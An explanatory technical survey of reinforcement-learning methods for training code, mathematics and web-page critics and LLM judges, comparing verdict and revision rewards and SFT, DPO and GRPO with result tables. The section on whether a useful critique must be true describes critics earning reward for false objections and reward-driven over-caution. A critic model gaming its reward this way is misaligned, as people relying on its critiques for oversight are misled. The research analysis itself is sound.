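*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic for code with a method called CTRL. A fixed answering model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, writes a program. The critic, which starts as a copy of the same model, reads the program without running it and writes an analysis, suggested changes and a verdict. The answering model then revises its program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise, regardless of the critic's verdict.

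Useful critiques are rare at first, so the team began with supervised fine-tuning. They had the model write critiques with the test results in view, then trained the critic to produce the same critiques without them. Reinforcement learning came second. These are the results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, as shares of all programs:

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs spoiled | Right after revision |
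|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% |
| Untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| Fine-tuned | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| Fine-tuned, then revision reward | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

Only 7.88% of the programs were correct at first. With critiques from the fine-tuned critic, the answering model broke 38% of those correct programs. Reinforcement learning cut that share to 11%, and this reduction accounted for almost two thirds of its benefit.

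The critic's verdicts hardly improved overall in this second stage. Fine-tuning had raised their average F1 score over passing and failing programs from 61.2% to 68.6%, and training with the revision reward raised it only to 69.1%. The F1 score rose for one kind of program and fell for the other.

### Three rewards for a revised answer

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found the same kind of trade-off in mathematics, and in their experiments it did more damage. They began with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They trained an answering model to follow critiques faithfully, then kept it fixed while the critic learned. Write a = 1 if the original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a′ for the same thing after revision. They tried three rewards:

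- final correctness: R = a′
- improvement: R = a′ − a
- correction: R = 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong

The first two rewards produced over-cautious critics, which encouraged the answering model to leave its answers alone. The model spoiled fewer right answers but got little better at fixing wrong ones. The correction reward produced aggressive critics, which helped the model fix more wrong answers but kept leading it to spoil right ones. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

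It makes sense that the first two rewards had similar effects. If all the critiques in a group concern the same answer, subtracting *a* lowers every reward by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged.

An example shows why the third differs. Suppose 66% of answers start out right, which is about the 3B model's score on GSM8K. Suppose also that when the critic objects, the answering model fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones. Answers the critic approves stay unchanged.

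| Critic | Final correctness | Improvement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.66 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Objects to everything | 0.63 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Gives the right verdict 80% of the time | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

A critic that objects to every answer receives as much correction reward as a critic with good judgement, even though objecting to every answer leaves fewer answers correct than before.

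Suppose the critic puts the chance that an answer is wrong at p. Under the first two rewards, objecting raises the expected reward if 0.3p is greater than 0.2(1 − p), that is, if p is above 40%. Under the correction reward, spoiling a right answer reduces the reward by only 0.2, so objecting raises the expected reward once p is above 12%. The critic is probably cautious because its critiques rarely fix wrong answers. If objections fixed only 10% of wrong answers, the 40% threshold would rise to 67%, and the critic would maximize its expected reward by approving any answer it wasn't fairly sure was wrong.

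### Verdicts first, corrections second

Xi and colleagues split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic gets a plain verdict reward for judging whether the original answer is right. In the second, the reward is

R = a′ + β × (verdict reward),

minus the usual penalty for drift (the KL penalty), here measured from the critic that came out of the first stage.

The verdict term moves the threshold for objecting towards 50%. Xi and colleagues give its weight, β, as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another. In the example where objections fix only 10% of wrong answers, the threshold falls from 67% to 57% if β is 0.2, and to 52% if β is 0.9.

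For the main experiments, they trained critics on three sets of mathematics problems. These are the results with 7B models, where "CTRL" means a critic that they trained on the same problems with CTRL's revision reward:

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Average verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Fine-tuned | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 71.9% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 75.5% |
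| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 84.6% |

The headline gain of 9.02 percentage points is the average improvement on these three sets over the answering model with no critic. The average gain was 5.70 points on SVAMP and TheoremQA, two sets not used in training. Critique-RL's lead over the CTRL critic is much smaller, at 3.9 points on the first three sets and about 2.5 on the other two.

A comparison with no critic also attributes to the critic any gain from giving the answering model a second attempt. To address this, Xi and colleagues trained an answering model directly with reinforcement learning on MATH and took a vote over 12 of its answers. This scored 56.8%, below the 58.4% from one answer, one critique and one revision.

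The 3B results show what each part of the training contributes:

| Training after fine-tuning | MATH, revised answers | MATH, verdicts | AQuA, revised answers | AQuA, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| Revision reward only (CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.5% | 62.2% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
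| Both, but no verdict reward or KL penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |

A critic trained only on verdict rewards helped the answering model about as much as one trained only on revision rewards, but neither reward was enough alone. Without the verdict reward and KL penalty in the second stage, the critic's verdict accuracy on AQuA fell back to its level before reinforcement learning. A verdict reward can't teach a critic how to explain a correction, but in these experiments the critic needed one to learn when to object and to keep that ability while it learned to explain.

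The case for two separate stages is weaker than the case for using both rewards. Skipping the first stage lowered the score by only 1 point on MATH and seven questions out of 254 on AQuA, and it also meant up to 500 fewer training steps.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, had tested a similar staged method a few months earlier, with a check on the effect of longer training. Their revision reward is the share of eight revised answers that are right, and the critic gets it only for a wrong answer that it has called wrong. On olympiad problems, a 14B critic's revised answers scored as follows:

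| Training | Right after revision |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 46.6% |
| Then verdict reward | 51.4% |
| Then more verdict reward | 53.6% |
| Then verdict and revision rewards instead | 55.7% |
| Both rewards straight after fine-tuning | 54.3% |

The verdict reward alone accounts for 7.0 of the 9.1 points gained. This is partly because the answering model revised only answers the critic rejected, so better verdicts left more right answers unchanged. With a stronger starting model, adding the revision reward made no real difference on the same problems (80.4% before and 80.3% after).

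### Separate, mixed and staged rewards for web pages

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, compared the options on a different task, writing working web pages. A single 9B model writes a page, criticises it and revises it. As critic, it reads the code without running it, marks each requirement as met or unmet, and suggests fixes. A browser then tests the page, which provides two rewards for the critic:

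- verdict accuracy, D = (share of unmet requirements marked unmet) + (share of met requirements marked met) − 1
- helpfulness, H = average score of three revised pages − score of the original page

If a page has both met and unmet requirements, a critic that marks them all the same way gets D = 0, so a constant verdict earns nothing. The staged version uses D for the first 15 updates and H + 0.2D after that. The scores below are out of 100 on two benchmarks:

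| Critic's reward | WebRise, first page | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, first page | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D only | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| H only | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| H + 0.2D from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
| D, then H + 0.2D | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

The staged reward gave the best final pages on both benchmarks. Mixing the rewards from the start did no better than rewarding verdict accuracy alone, although mixing them mostly helped in the two mathematics studies.

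But most of the staged version's lead was present in the first page, before any critique. Because one model plays all three roles, changing the critic's reward also changes how the model writes pages. In the staged version, revision added 2.4 points on WebRise and 4.7 on WebGen-Bench, less than the 3.7 and 11.9 it added with helpfulness alone. The final scores are therefore poor evidence that the staged critic was better. The smaller gains don't mean it was worse, since better first pages leave less to fix.

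In individual cases, critiques with the same verdicts differed in how useful their advice was. Two critiques of a petition page marked the same requirements as unmet, so they had the same D. One found the error that disabled the signing button when the dialog opened, and the revision based on it worked. The other blamed the way the dialog closed, and the button stayed broken. The first critique could earn a higher reward only through helpfulness.

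### Whether a useful critique must be true

Suppose a critic reviews the answer that used the simple interest formula and wrongly says the multiplication contains a mistake. The answering model starts again, happens to use the compound formula this time, and gets the right total. The critic earns full reward in both stages of Critique-RL because it called a wrong answer wrong and the revision is right. Neither stage's reward depends on whether the error the critic named is real. DeepSeek's first proof checker could invent errors in flawed proofs for the same reason.

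Models sometimes correct themselves after feedback that contains no information about the mistake. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replied to models' solutions to science questions with stock phrases that challenged the answer, asked for a check or expressed agreement. An untrained 9B model changed 2.8% of its answers from wrong to right and 2.7% from right to wrong. Training it with a reward for the final answer raised both figures by about one percentage point. When the reward instead depended on how the answer changed, with a penalty for abandoning a right answer, the figures were 7.5% and 3.3%. A critic paired with that model could earn revision rewards for critiques that contain almost no information.

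Xi and colleagues' results contain a likely example. They paired their critics with a stronger answering model, which at first got 21.6% of TheoremQA questions right. The CTRL critic's verdicts were right only 21.3% of the time, about what a critic would score by approving everything. Yet the answering model's score rose to 29.0% after revision. Critique-RL's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, but with its critiques the answering model's revised score was only slightly higher, at 30.4%.

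The content of a critique still matters on average. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, had an 8B model revise pieces of writing with different kinds of feedback, and measured the gain on a 100-point scale:

| Feedback | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, only a second attempt | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | +1.01 |
| Critique of a different piece | +0.55 |
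| Critique of the piece itself | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain came without any critique, but a critique of the wrong piece did worse than none. This suggests that false objections usually help less than true ones. If so, a revision reward will favour true objections on average. As with a verdict reward, this effect is only as strong as the difference in how often true and false objections lead to a right answer.

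Xi and colleagues also had GPT-4o check 600 critiques from their critic that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Given the correct solutions, GPT-4o judged that 96.2% of these critiques had the right verdict and rated 93.3% as high quality. So most successful critiques seem to be sound, at least in mathematics, where a false diagnosis often does little to help correct an answer. The sample leaves out critiques that failed or that made a right answer wrong, so the critic's overall rate of false objections could be much higher.

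A false objection to something that already works may also do no harm. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, the critic claimed that a hidden checkbox broke a working message selector. The revision changed the checkbox and the selector kept working. A helpfulness reward doesn't penalise that mistake but a verdict reward does, which is another reason to keep the verdict reward. The verdict reward doesn't penalise the false complaint about the multiplication, because the verdict there was right.

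Accurate critiques can also fail to correct an answer. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep a wrong answer despite targeted critiques from a critic that had seen the right answer. Meng and colleagues describe a critique that correctly identified a missing line of code. One revision added the line and passed the test, while another left it out and failed. Averaging the reward over several revisions reduces the effect of this random variation, but a critic may still learn to avoid sound advice that its answering model can't follow.

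If a critique only has to improve another model's answer, a false objection is good enough when it leads to a better answer. But a person who wants to confirm a flaw, as in Saunders and colleagues' plan for oversight, needs the objection to be true.

Kim and colleagues tried to reward both the quality of the critique and the improvement in the revision. A larger model reads the original, the critique and the revision together, and gives a high score only if the critique names a real weakness, the answering model acts on it, and that aspect improves. A critic trained this way produced the gain of 2.78 points in the table, compared with 2.11 for a critic rewarded only for better revisions and 1.90 for one rewarded only for the quality of the critique. The combined reward brings back the cost and risk that revision rewards were meant to avoid, because a model again has to decide whether a criticism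 is valid.

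## Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning on critiques

CTRL and Critique-RL both fine-tuned their critics on written critiques before using any reward. Other developers use only reinforcement learning or only fine-tuning. In published comparisons, judges trained with a verdict reward usually give more accurate verdicts than judges trained by supervised fine-tuning, but often by only a few points. Several comparisons used different data for the two methods, and none of the judge comparisons below is described as using equal computation for both.

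### What each method teaches

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on critiques, a person or a stronger model writes a critique, and training raises the probability that the judge gives to each token of it. For a critique of T tokens, training minimises

L = −[log π(y₁) + log π(y₂) + … + log π(y_T)],

where π(y_t) is the probability the judge gives to token t after reading the question, the answers and the critique so far. A 300-token critique therefore provides 300 targets.

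A token to which the judge gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total loss, and one to which it gave 0.05 adds 3.0, so training concentrates on words the judge rated unlikely. In the compound interest example, those might be "uses the simple interest formula", which is the reason worth learning, or the teacher's habitual opening, "Upon careful examination". Learning either phrase lowers the loss, so a judge can reduce it a lot by copying style.

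A judge trained with a verdict reward learns its own way of checking and practices on its own mistakes, which a teacher's critiques rarely contain. But it receives only one number as feedback on a 500-token critique.

### Filtered self-training and DPO

Two older methods fall between supervised fine-tuning on critiques and reinforcement learning. In filtered self-training, also called rejection sampling, the judge writes several critiques of each pair, and the developer discards those with wrong verdicts and fine-tunes the judge on the rest. In the compound interest example, this keeps five of the eight rollouts, two that cite the formula and three that cite the headings. If the judge learned to reproduce those five exactly, the share citing the formula would rise from 2 in 8 to 2 in 5.

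The judge that finds the flaw in 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest would go from 40% sound critiques to 57% after one round of filtering and 73% after two. Each round multiplies the odds of a sound critique by α/β, where α is how often sound critiques reach the right verdict and β is how often unsound ones do. Filtering therefore favours sound critiques when α > β, the same condition as for a verdict reward. Unlike GRPO, it never trains the judge against critiques that reached the wrong verdict.

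Direct preference optimization (DPO) does use the failures. It takes a pair of critiques, y⁺ with the right verdict and y⁻ with the wrong one, and minimises

L = −log σ(k × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting judge, k is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the judge makes y⁺ more likely and y⁻ less likely than they were at the start. If y⁺ praises the headings and y⁻ spots the wrong formula but then prefers B for its tone, DPO reinforces praising the headings, just as GRPO would.

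| Method | Who writes the critiques | What the judge learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on critiques | A person or a stronger model | Every token of a good critique |
| Filtered self-training | The judge | Every token of critiques with right verdicts |
| DPO | Usually the judge, before each round | Which critique of a pair had the right verdict |
| GRPO | The judge, afresh at every step | How each verdict compares with others in its group |

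### J1 against DPO and distillation

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* introduced EvalPlanner, a judge that plans its evaluation before carrying it out. Its developers used two rounds of DPO on the same 22,000 pairs that J1 later learned from with GRPO. Whitehouse and colleagues compared the two judges, both built from Llama models, at two sizes:

| Benchmark | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
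|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 53.0 | 59.2 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 83.0 | 85.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 73.4 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 30.2 | 42.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 45.3 | 48.3 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

At 8B, J1 scored higher on every benchmark. At 70B, it scored slightly lower on RewardBench and led by 12 pairs on JudgeBench and 8 on FollowBenchEval. Its 2.7-point lead on PPE Correctness is more trustworthy because that test has 12,700 pairs.

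J1's lead over EvalPlanner doesn't come from its prompt. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the 8B J1 with a prompt that asks for a plan first, as EvalPlanner's does, it scored 44.3 on JudgeBench and 71.8 on RM-Bench, still well ahead of EvalPlanner.

The J1 paper also compares J1 with a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning traces from its R1 model. Both started from the same 70B model, which scored 48.6 on JudgeBench. J1's training raised that score to 60.0, while fine-tuning on the R1 traces lowered it slightly, to 46.0. On RM-Bench, fine-tuning on the traces raised the score from 69.5 to 80.8, close to J1's 82.7. The traces are solutions to general problems, not evaluations of answers, so this comparison doesn't test fine-tuning on critiques.

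### Think-J: adding bad examples

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) compared several methods using the same starting models and preference data. Every version also learned from 707 judgements by DeepSeek-R1. For DPO, they trained a helper model to write a critique defending any verdict it was given. The helper argued for the opposite of each verdict the judge reached, so every pair had a good critique for the correct verdict and a bad one for the wrong verdict.

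These are the overall scores on RewardBench. "Correct critiques" means SFT on the good critique from each of those pairs, and "Think-J" means DPO or GRPO, whichever scored higher.

| Starting model and data | 707 judgements only | SFT on verdicts | SFT on correct critiques | Think-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HH-RLHF | 76.5 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 76.5 | 54.6 | 74.8 | 84.1 |
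| Qwen2.5 7B, HH-RLHF | 80.0 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 | 80.0 | 83.5 | 79.8 | 85.3 |

Adding correct critiques from the larger datasets never improved on training with the 707 judgements alone. Huang, He and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to learn from bad examples too, and their other results support this. On HelpSteer2, DPO scored 83.2 with Llama and 83.3 with Qwen, and GRPO scored 84.1 and 85.3. Most of the improvement over training on correct critiques came with DPO, and GRPO added about one point with Llama and two with Qwen.

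Choosing the better of two methods by its benchmark score slightly inflates Think-J's result. The paper also reports the 79.8 in the last row, with the same category scores, as the result of a PPO run, so one of the entries is probably a copying error.

### JudgeLRM: agreeing with GPT-4 and agreeing with people

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4, once with SFT and once with GRPO. The table shows how often each judge agreed with two sets of test labels.

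| Judge | GPT-4's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, SFT | 83.6% | 70.6% |
| 3B, GRPO | 83.7% | 77.7% |
| 7B, SFT | 82.0% | 73.6% |
| 7B, GRPO | 83.7% | 78.3% |

SFT nearly matched GRPO at reproducing the judgements of GPT-4, which had supplied the training labels, but was clearly worse at predicting human preferences.

The reward depended on more than the verdict. It gave 2 points for ranking the answers correctly and −1.5 otherwise, plus up to 1.2 more for scores close to GPT-4's and a wide enough gap between the answers' scores. Without those extra points, the 7B judge's agreement with people fell to 75.8%, which removed more than half of its lead over SFT.

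The order of the output may account for some of the rest. In the paper's example, the SFT judge scores the answers before explaining the scores. It gives 5 out of 10 to both a useful list of dates in American history and a rambling answer that repeats itself. The GRPO judge writes its reasoning first, including that the rambling answer dates the country's founding to 1775, then gives the list a 9 and the rambling answer a 2. An SFT judge trained to reason first would have made for a fairer comparison.

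Chen, Hu and colleagues also had a language model rate how much reasoning each comparison needed. The two 7B judges tied on questions about office software, where 7% of comparisons needed reasoning. On entertainment questions, where 29% did, the GRPO judge led by 4.5 points of F1. The other three categories fall neatly in between. Each category has only 104 to 195 comparisons, so some of that neatness must be luck, but the trend fits the prediction that a verdict reward helps most where the verdict depends on reasoning.

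### RM-R1 and JURIST

For *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 9,000 critiques by stronger models, then used GRPO with a reward of 1 or −1 for the verdict. Their tests on RewardBench separate the two stages:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8 |
| SFT on critiques | 89.0 |
| GRPO | 90.8 |
| SFT on critiques, then GRPO | 91.4 |

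Reinforcement learning produced 5.0 of the 5.6 points gained, although the paper says that it is insufficient alone. Part of that 5.0-point gain came from a prompt that tells the judge to solve reasoning problems itself and to write a scoring rubric for chat. With a plainer prompt, GRPO alone reached 89.5.

GRPO used the full training set and SFT used only a subset, so the two weren't compared on the same data. Averaged over three benchmarks, SFT on the 9,000 critiques scored 79.2, while SFT on verdicts alone scored 77.4 despite using the full dataset, which is much larger. The complete method scored 81.2.

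In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge to pick the best of several programs. The training pairs came mostly from older, easier problems, with a small set closer to the test problems. All the judges in the table started from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. The figures are the share of problems for which the chosen program passed its tests.

| Training | All 131 problems | Hard problems |
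|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 62.0% |
| SFT on 442 pairs with programs by strong models | 82.1% | 65.9% |
| GRPO on the small set only | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| GRPO on the large, older set | 83.4% | 69.0% |

GRPO on the large set beat SFT, but it was trained on far more data. On the small set, which drew on the same strong models as the SFT pairs, GRPO did no better than SFT. The amount of data may therefore explain the whole difference. Qin and colleagues also used DPO, but on a 14-billion-parameter model, so those results can't be compared with these.

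### Why many systems fine-tune first

GRPO can only reinforce critiques that the judge already writes. If a judge finds the decisive flaw in 1% of its rollouts, about 8% of groups of eight contain such a rollout. If fine-tuning on good critiques raises the judge's rate to 20%, 83% of groups do. Fine-tuning also teaches the output format, which is why Chen, Li and colleagues could leave out a format reward.

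Fine-tuning first may also make training steadier. When a 14B judge was trained with GRPO from the start, its critiques grew longer and its reward dropped sharply near the end. The reward rose smoothly when GRPO followed fine-tuning, but the two runs used different reward formulas, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

The choice of critiques matters more than having some. Huang, He and colleagues tried three starting points for Llama 3 8B on HelpSteer2:

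| Fine-tuning first | Then DPO | Then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| R1's full reasoning | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| R1's closing explanation only | 83.2 | 84.1 |

After GRPO, the judge performed worse if it had first been fine-tuned on R1's long deliberations than if it had not been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on only the short explanation at the end of the same outputs gave the best result. Huang, He and colleagues suggest that one key factor usually decides a comparison, so a long search adds little.

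J1 and JudgeLRM show that reinforcement learning can train a judge without fine-tuning it on critiques first. Fine-tuning also carries a risk that depends on how developers obtain the critiques. RM-R1 gave the teacher model the label and asked it to justify that choice. If the label is wrong or rests on taste, the judge learns to imitate a justification for a decision that the teacher didn't make.

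### Choosing criteria and applying them

Hong and colleagues distinguish choosing criteria from applying them, and argue that a verdict reward gives a judge little guidance on which criteria to choose. Suppose someone asks how to tell a friend that they can't come to the wedding. One answer covers every practical detail, and the other is brief and tactful. A judge that chooses completeness as its criterion and applies it perfectly will prefer the detailed answer, although the tactful one is better.

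A verdict reward gives that judge 0, the same as a judge that chose tact and then misread the answers. Annotators often write down which criterion decided the matter, but verdict-only training makes no use of their comments. Hong and colleagues use them through self-distillation, which works as follows:

1. The judge, as the student, writes a critique from the question and the two answers.
2. A second copy of the judge, the teacher, gets the same input plus the annotator's reason.
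3. At each position in the student's critique, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If s_t is everything before token t and z is the annotator's reason, the loss is the average over all positions of

KL(π(· | s_t) ‖ π(· | s_t, z)),

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student never sees z, so it has to learn which criteria fit which kinds of question. It also practises on its own text, as in reinforcement learning, while getting a target for every token, as in SFT.

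In one example, a student judge evaluating two stories gave an 83% probability to naming originality as a criterion. The annotator had stressed "factually verifiable" details, and the teacher gave more probability to words such as "correctness" and "fidelity". Words that name or define criteria made up 17% of the tokens in the critiques tested, but accounted for 44% of the total difference between student and teacher.

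Sometimes the annotator's reason makes the teacher surer of one word, and sometimes it opens up several suitable alternatives. Hong and colleagues argue that copying the first kind encourages the judge to memorise particular phrases. They measure the change by the entropy shift, the student's uncertainty minus the teacher's:

ΔH_t = H(π(· | s_t)) − H(π(· | s_t, z)).

The preferred version trains only on the 30% of positions where ΔH is lowest, which favours those where the teacher became less certain. The table compares this version with training on a verdict reward. Both start from the same 30-billion-parameter model and use the same pairs.

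| Category | Verdict reward | Self-distillation, all positions | Self-distillation, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, RM-Bench | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Factuality, RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Focus, RewardBench 2 | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| Code, RM-Bench | 79.7 | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| Mathematics, RM-Bench | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Mathematics, RewardBench 2 | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Safety, RewardBench 2 | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
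| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

On both this model and a 4B one, self-distillation scored 2 to 9 points higher than the verdict reward on chat, factuality and focus, which Hong and colleagues class as subjective. The verdict reward did about as well as self-distillation in mathematics and code. These results broadly support their division, but the categories are debatable. Factuality is partly objective, since whether an answer contains a false claim isn't a matter of taste. The verdict reward also did better on one of the two safety tests, where a judge has to decide how to weigh harm against helpfulness.

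At 30B, the overall gain depends on selecting which positions to train on. Training on all of them matched the verdict reward. Dropping 30% raised the average only to 80.6, and dropping 50% raised it to 80.7. Hong and colleagues reached 82.5 by dropping 70%, and they report the advantage of that setting on these same benchmarks.

The self-distilled judge also had the annotators' reasons, which the judge trained with the verdict reward lacked. The self-distilled judge scored 87.8 on RM-Bench, and the other scored 85.8. The Qwen team gained about as much on that benchmark by using such reasons in a reward, which suggests that the reasons matter more than the choice between a reward and imitation.

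Hong and colleagues also had their judges choose the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament. The winners picked by the self-distilled judge beat reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 56% for those picked by the verdict-only judge. The researchers did not train a policy model with either judge.

### Whether fine-tuning only memorises

Many papers on judges justify reinforcement learning with the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", from Chu and colleagues (2025). Their evidence included a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. When this rule changed, fine-tuned models failed and models trained by reinforcement learning did better.

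Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced SFT's failure on new rules more specifically to training instructions that never changed. When they showed fine-tuned models the new rules but marked the answers by the old ones, the models mostly did well. The models had learned the game but were ignoring the instructions. When the researchers varied the instructions and added worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. Judges usually learn from a single prompt template, so the same problem could explain why older fine-tuned judges overfitted to their training format.

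Stopping training too early can also make SFT look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on long mathematical solutions and tested them on other subjects. Performance often fell at first, then recovered and passed its starting level. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. The effect depends on the model, and weaker models copied the length of the solutions but not the reasoning. The fine-tuned models also became more willing to answer harmful requests.

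The two methods also often train on different amounts of data. On J1's 22,000 pairs, GRPO with five rollouts for each order of the two responses scores 220,000 critiques in one pass, while SFT with one critique per pair trains on 22,000. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, corrected for this difference in mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised a 7B model's average score on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse. SFT nearly matched reinforcement learning when it used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, and matched it when it used all 138,000 solutions, including the wrong ones.

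The best results came from a mixture of solutions, 90% from the model that had already been through reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, too, a model trained by reinforcement learning wrote the worked reasoning. So SFT can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but these experiments don't show that SFT would have worked as well without data from such a model.

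All three replies are about models that solve problems, and their remedy may not work as well for judgement models. Lucky guesses make up a much larger share of correct verdicts than of correct mathematical solutions, and collecting more correct verdicts would not change that share.

A judge can also score well by memorising its training set if researchers don't remove copies of training examples from the test. Hong and colleagues found that about 918 of the 1,553 validation examples left in HelpSteer3 after basic cleaning were exact copies of training examples.

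### Comparing the reasons

The comparisons of J1 with EvalPlanner, and those in Think-J, JudgeLRM, RM-R1, JURIST and the self-distillation paper, measure verdicts. None grades a sample of each method's rationales for soundness.

Chen, Li and colleagues compare two judges' rationales on a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge trained by GRPO alone prefers answer A because it is comprehensive and well organised. The judge that was fine-tuned before GRPO makes accuracy its main criterion and prefers B, objecting that A lists atypical symptoms such as vision loss. The second rationale sounds much better, but part of its case against A is wrong, because eye damage is a well-known complication of the disease.

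The closest evidence comes from studies of other questions. RightDiff's fine-tuned judge gave wrong reasons about twice as often after further training on verdicts alone. In the experiments on visual persuasion, fine-tuning on written reasons improved the match between answers and reasons more than answer-only GRPO did.

Imitation doesn't guarantee sound reasons either. The 7B RM-R1 judge learned from a stronger model's reasoning before it was rewarded for correct verdicts, yet it had the highest rate of flawed critiques of the judges compared in the RM-NLHF study.
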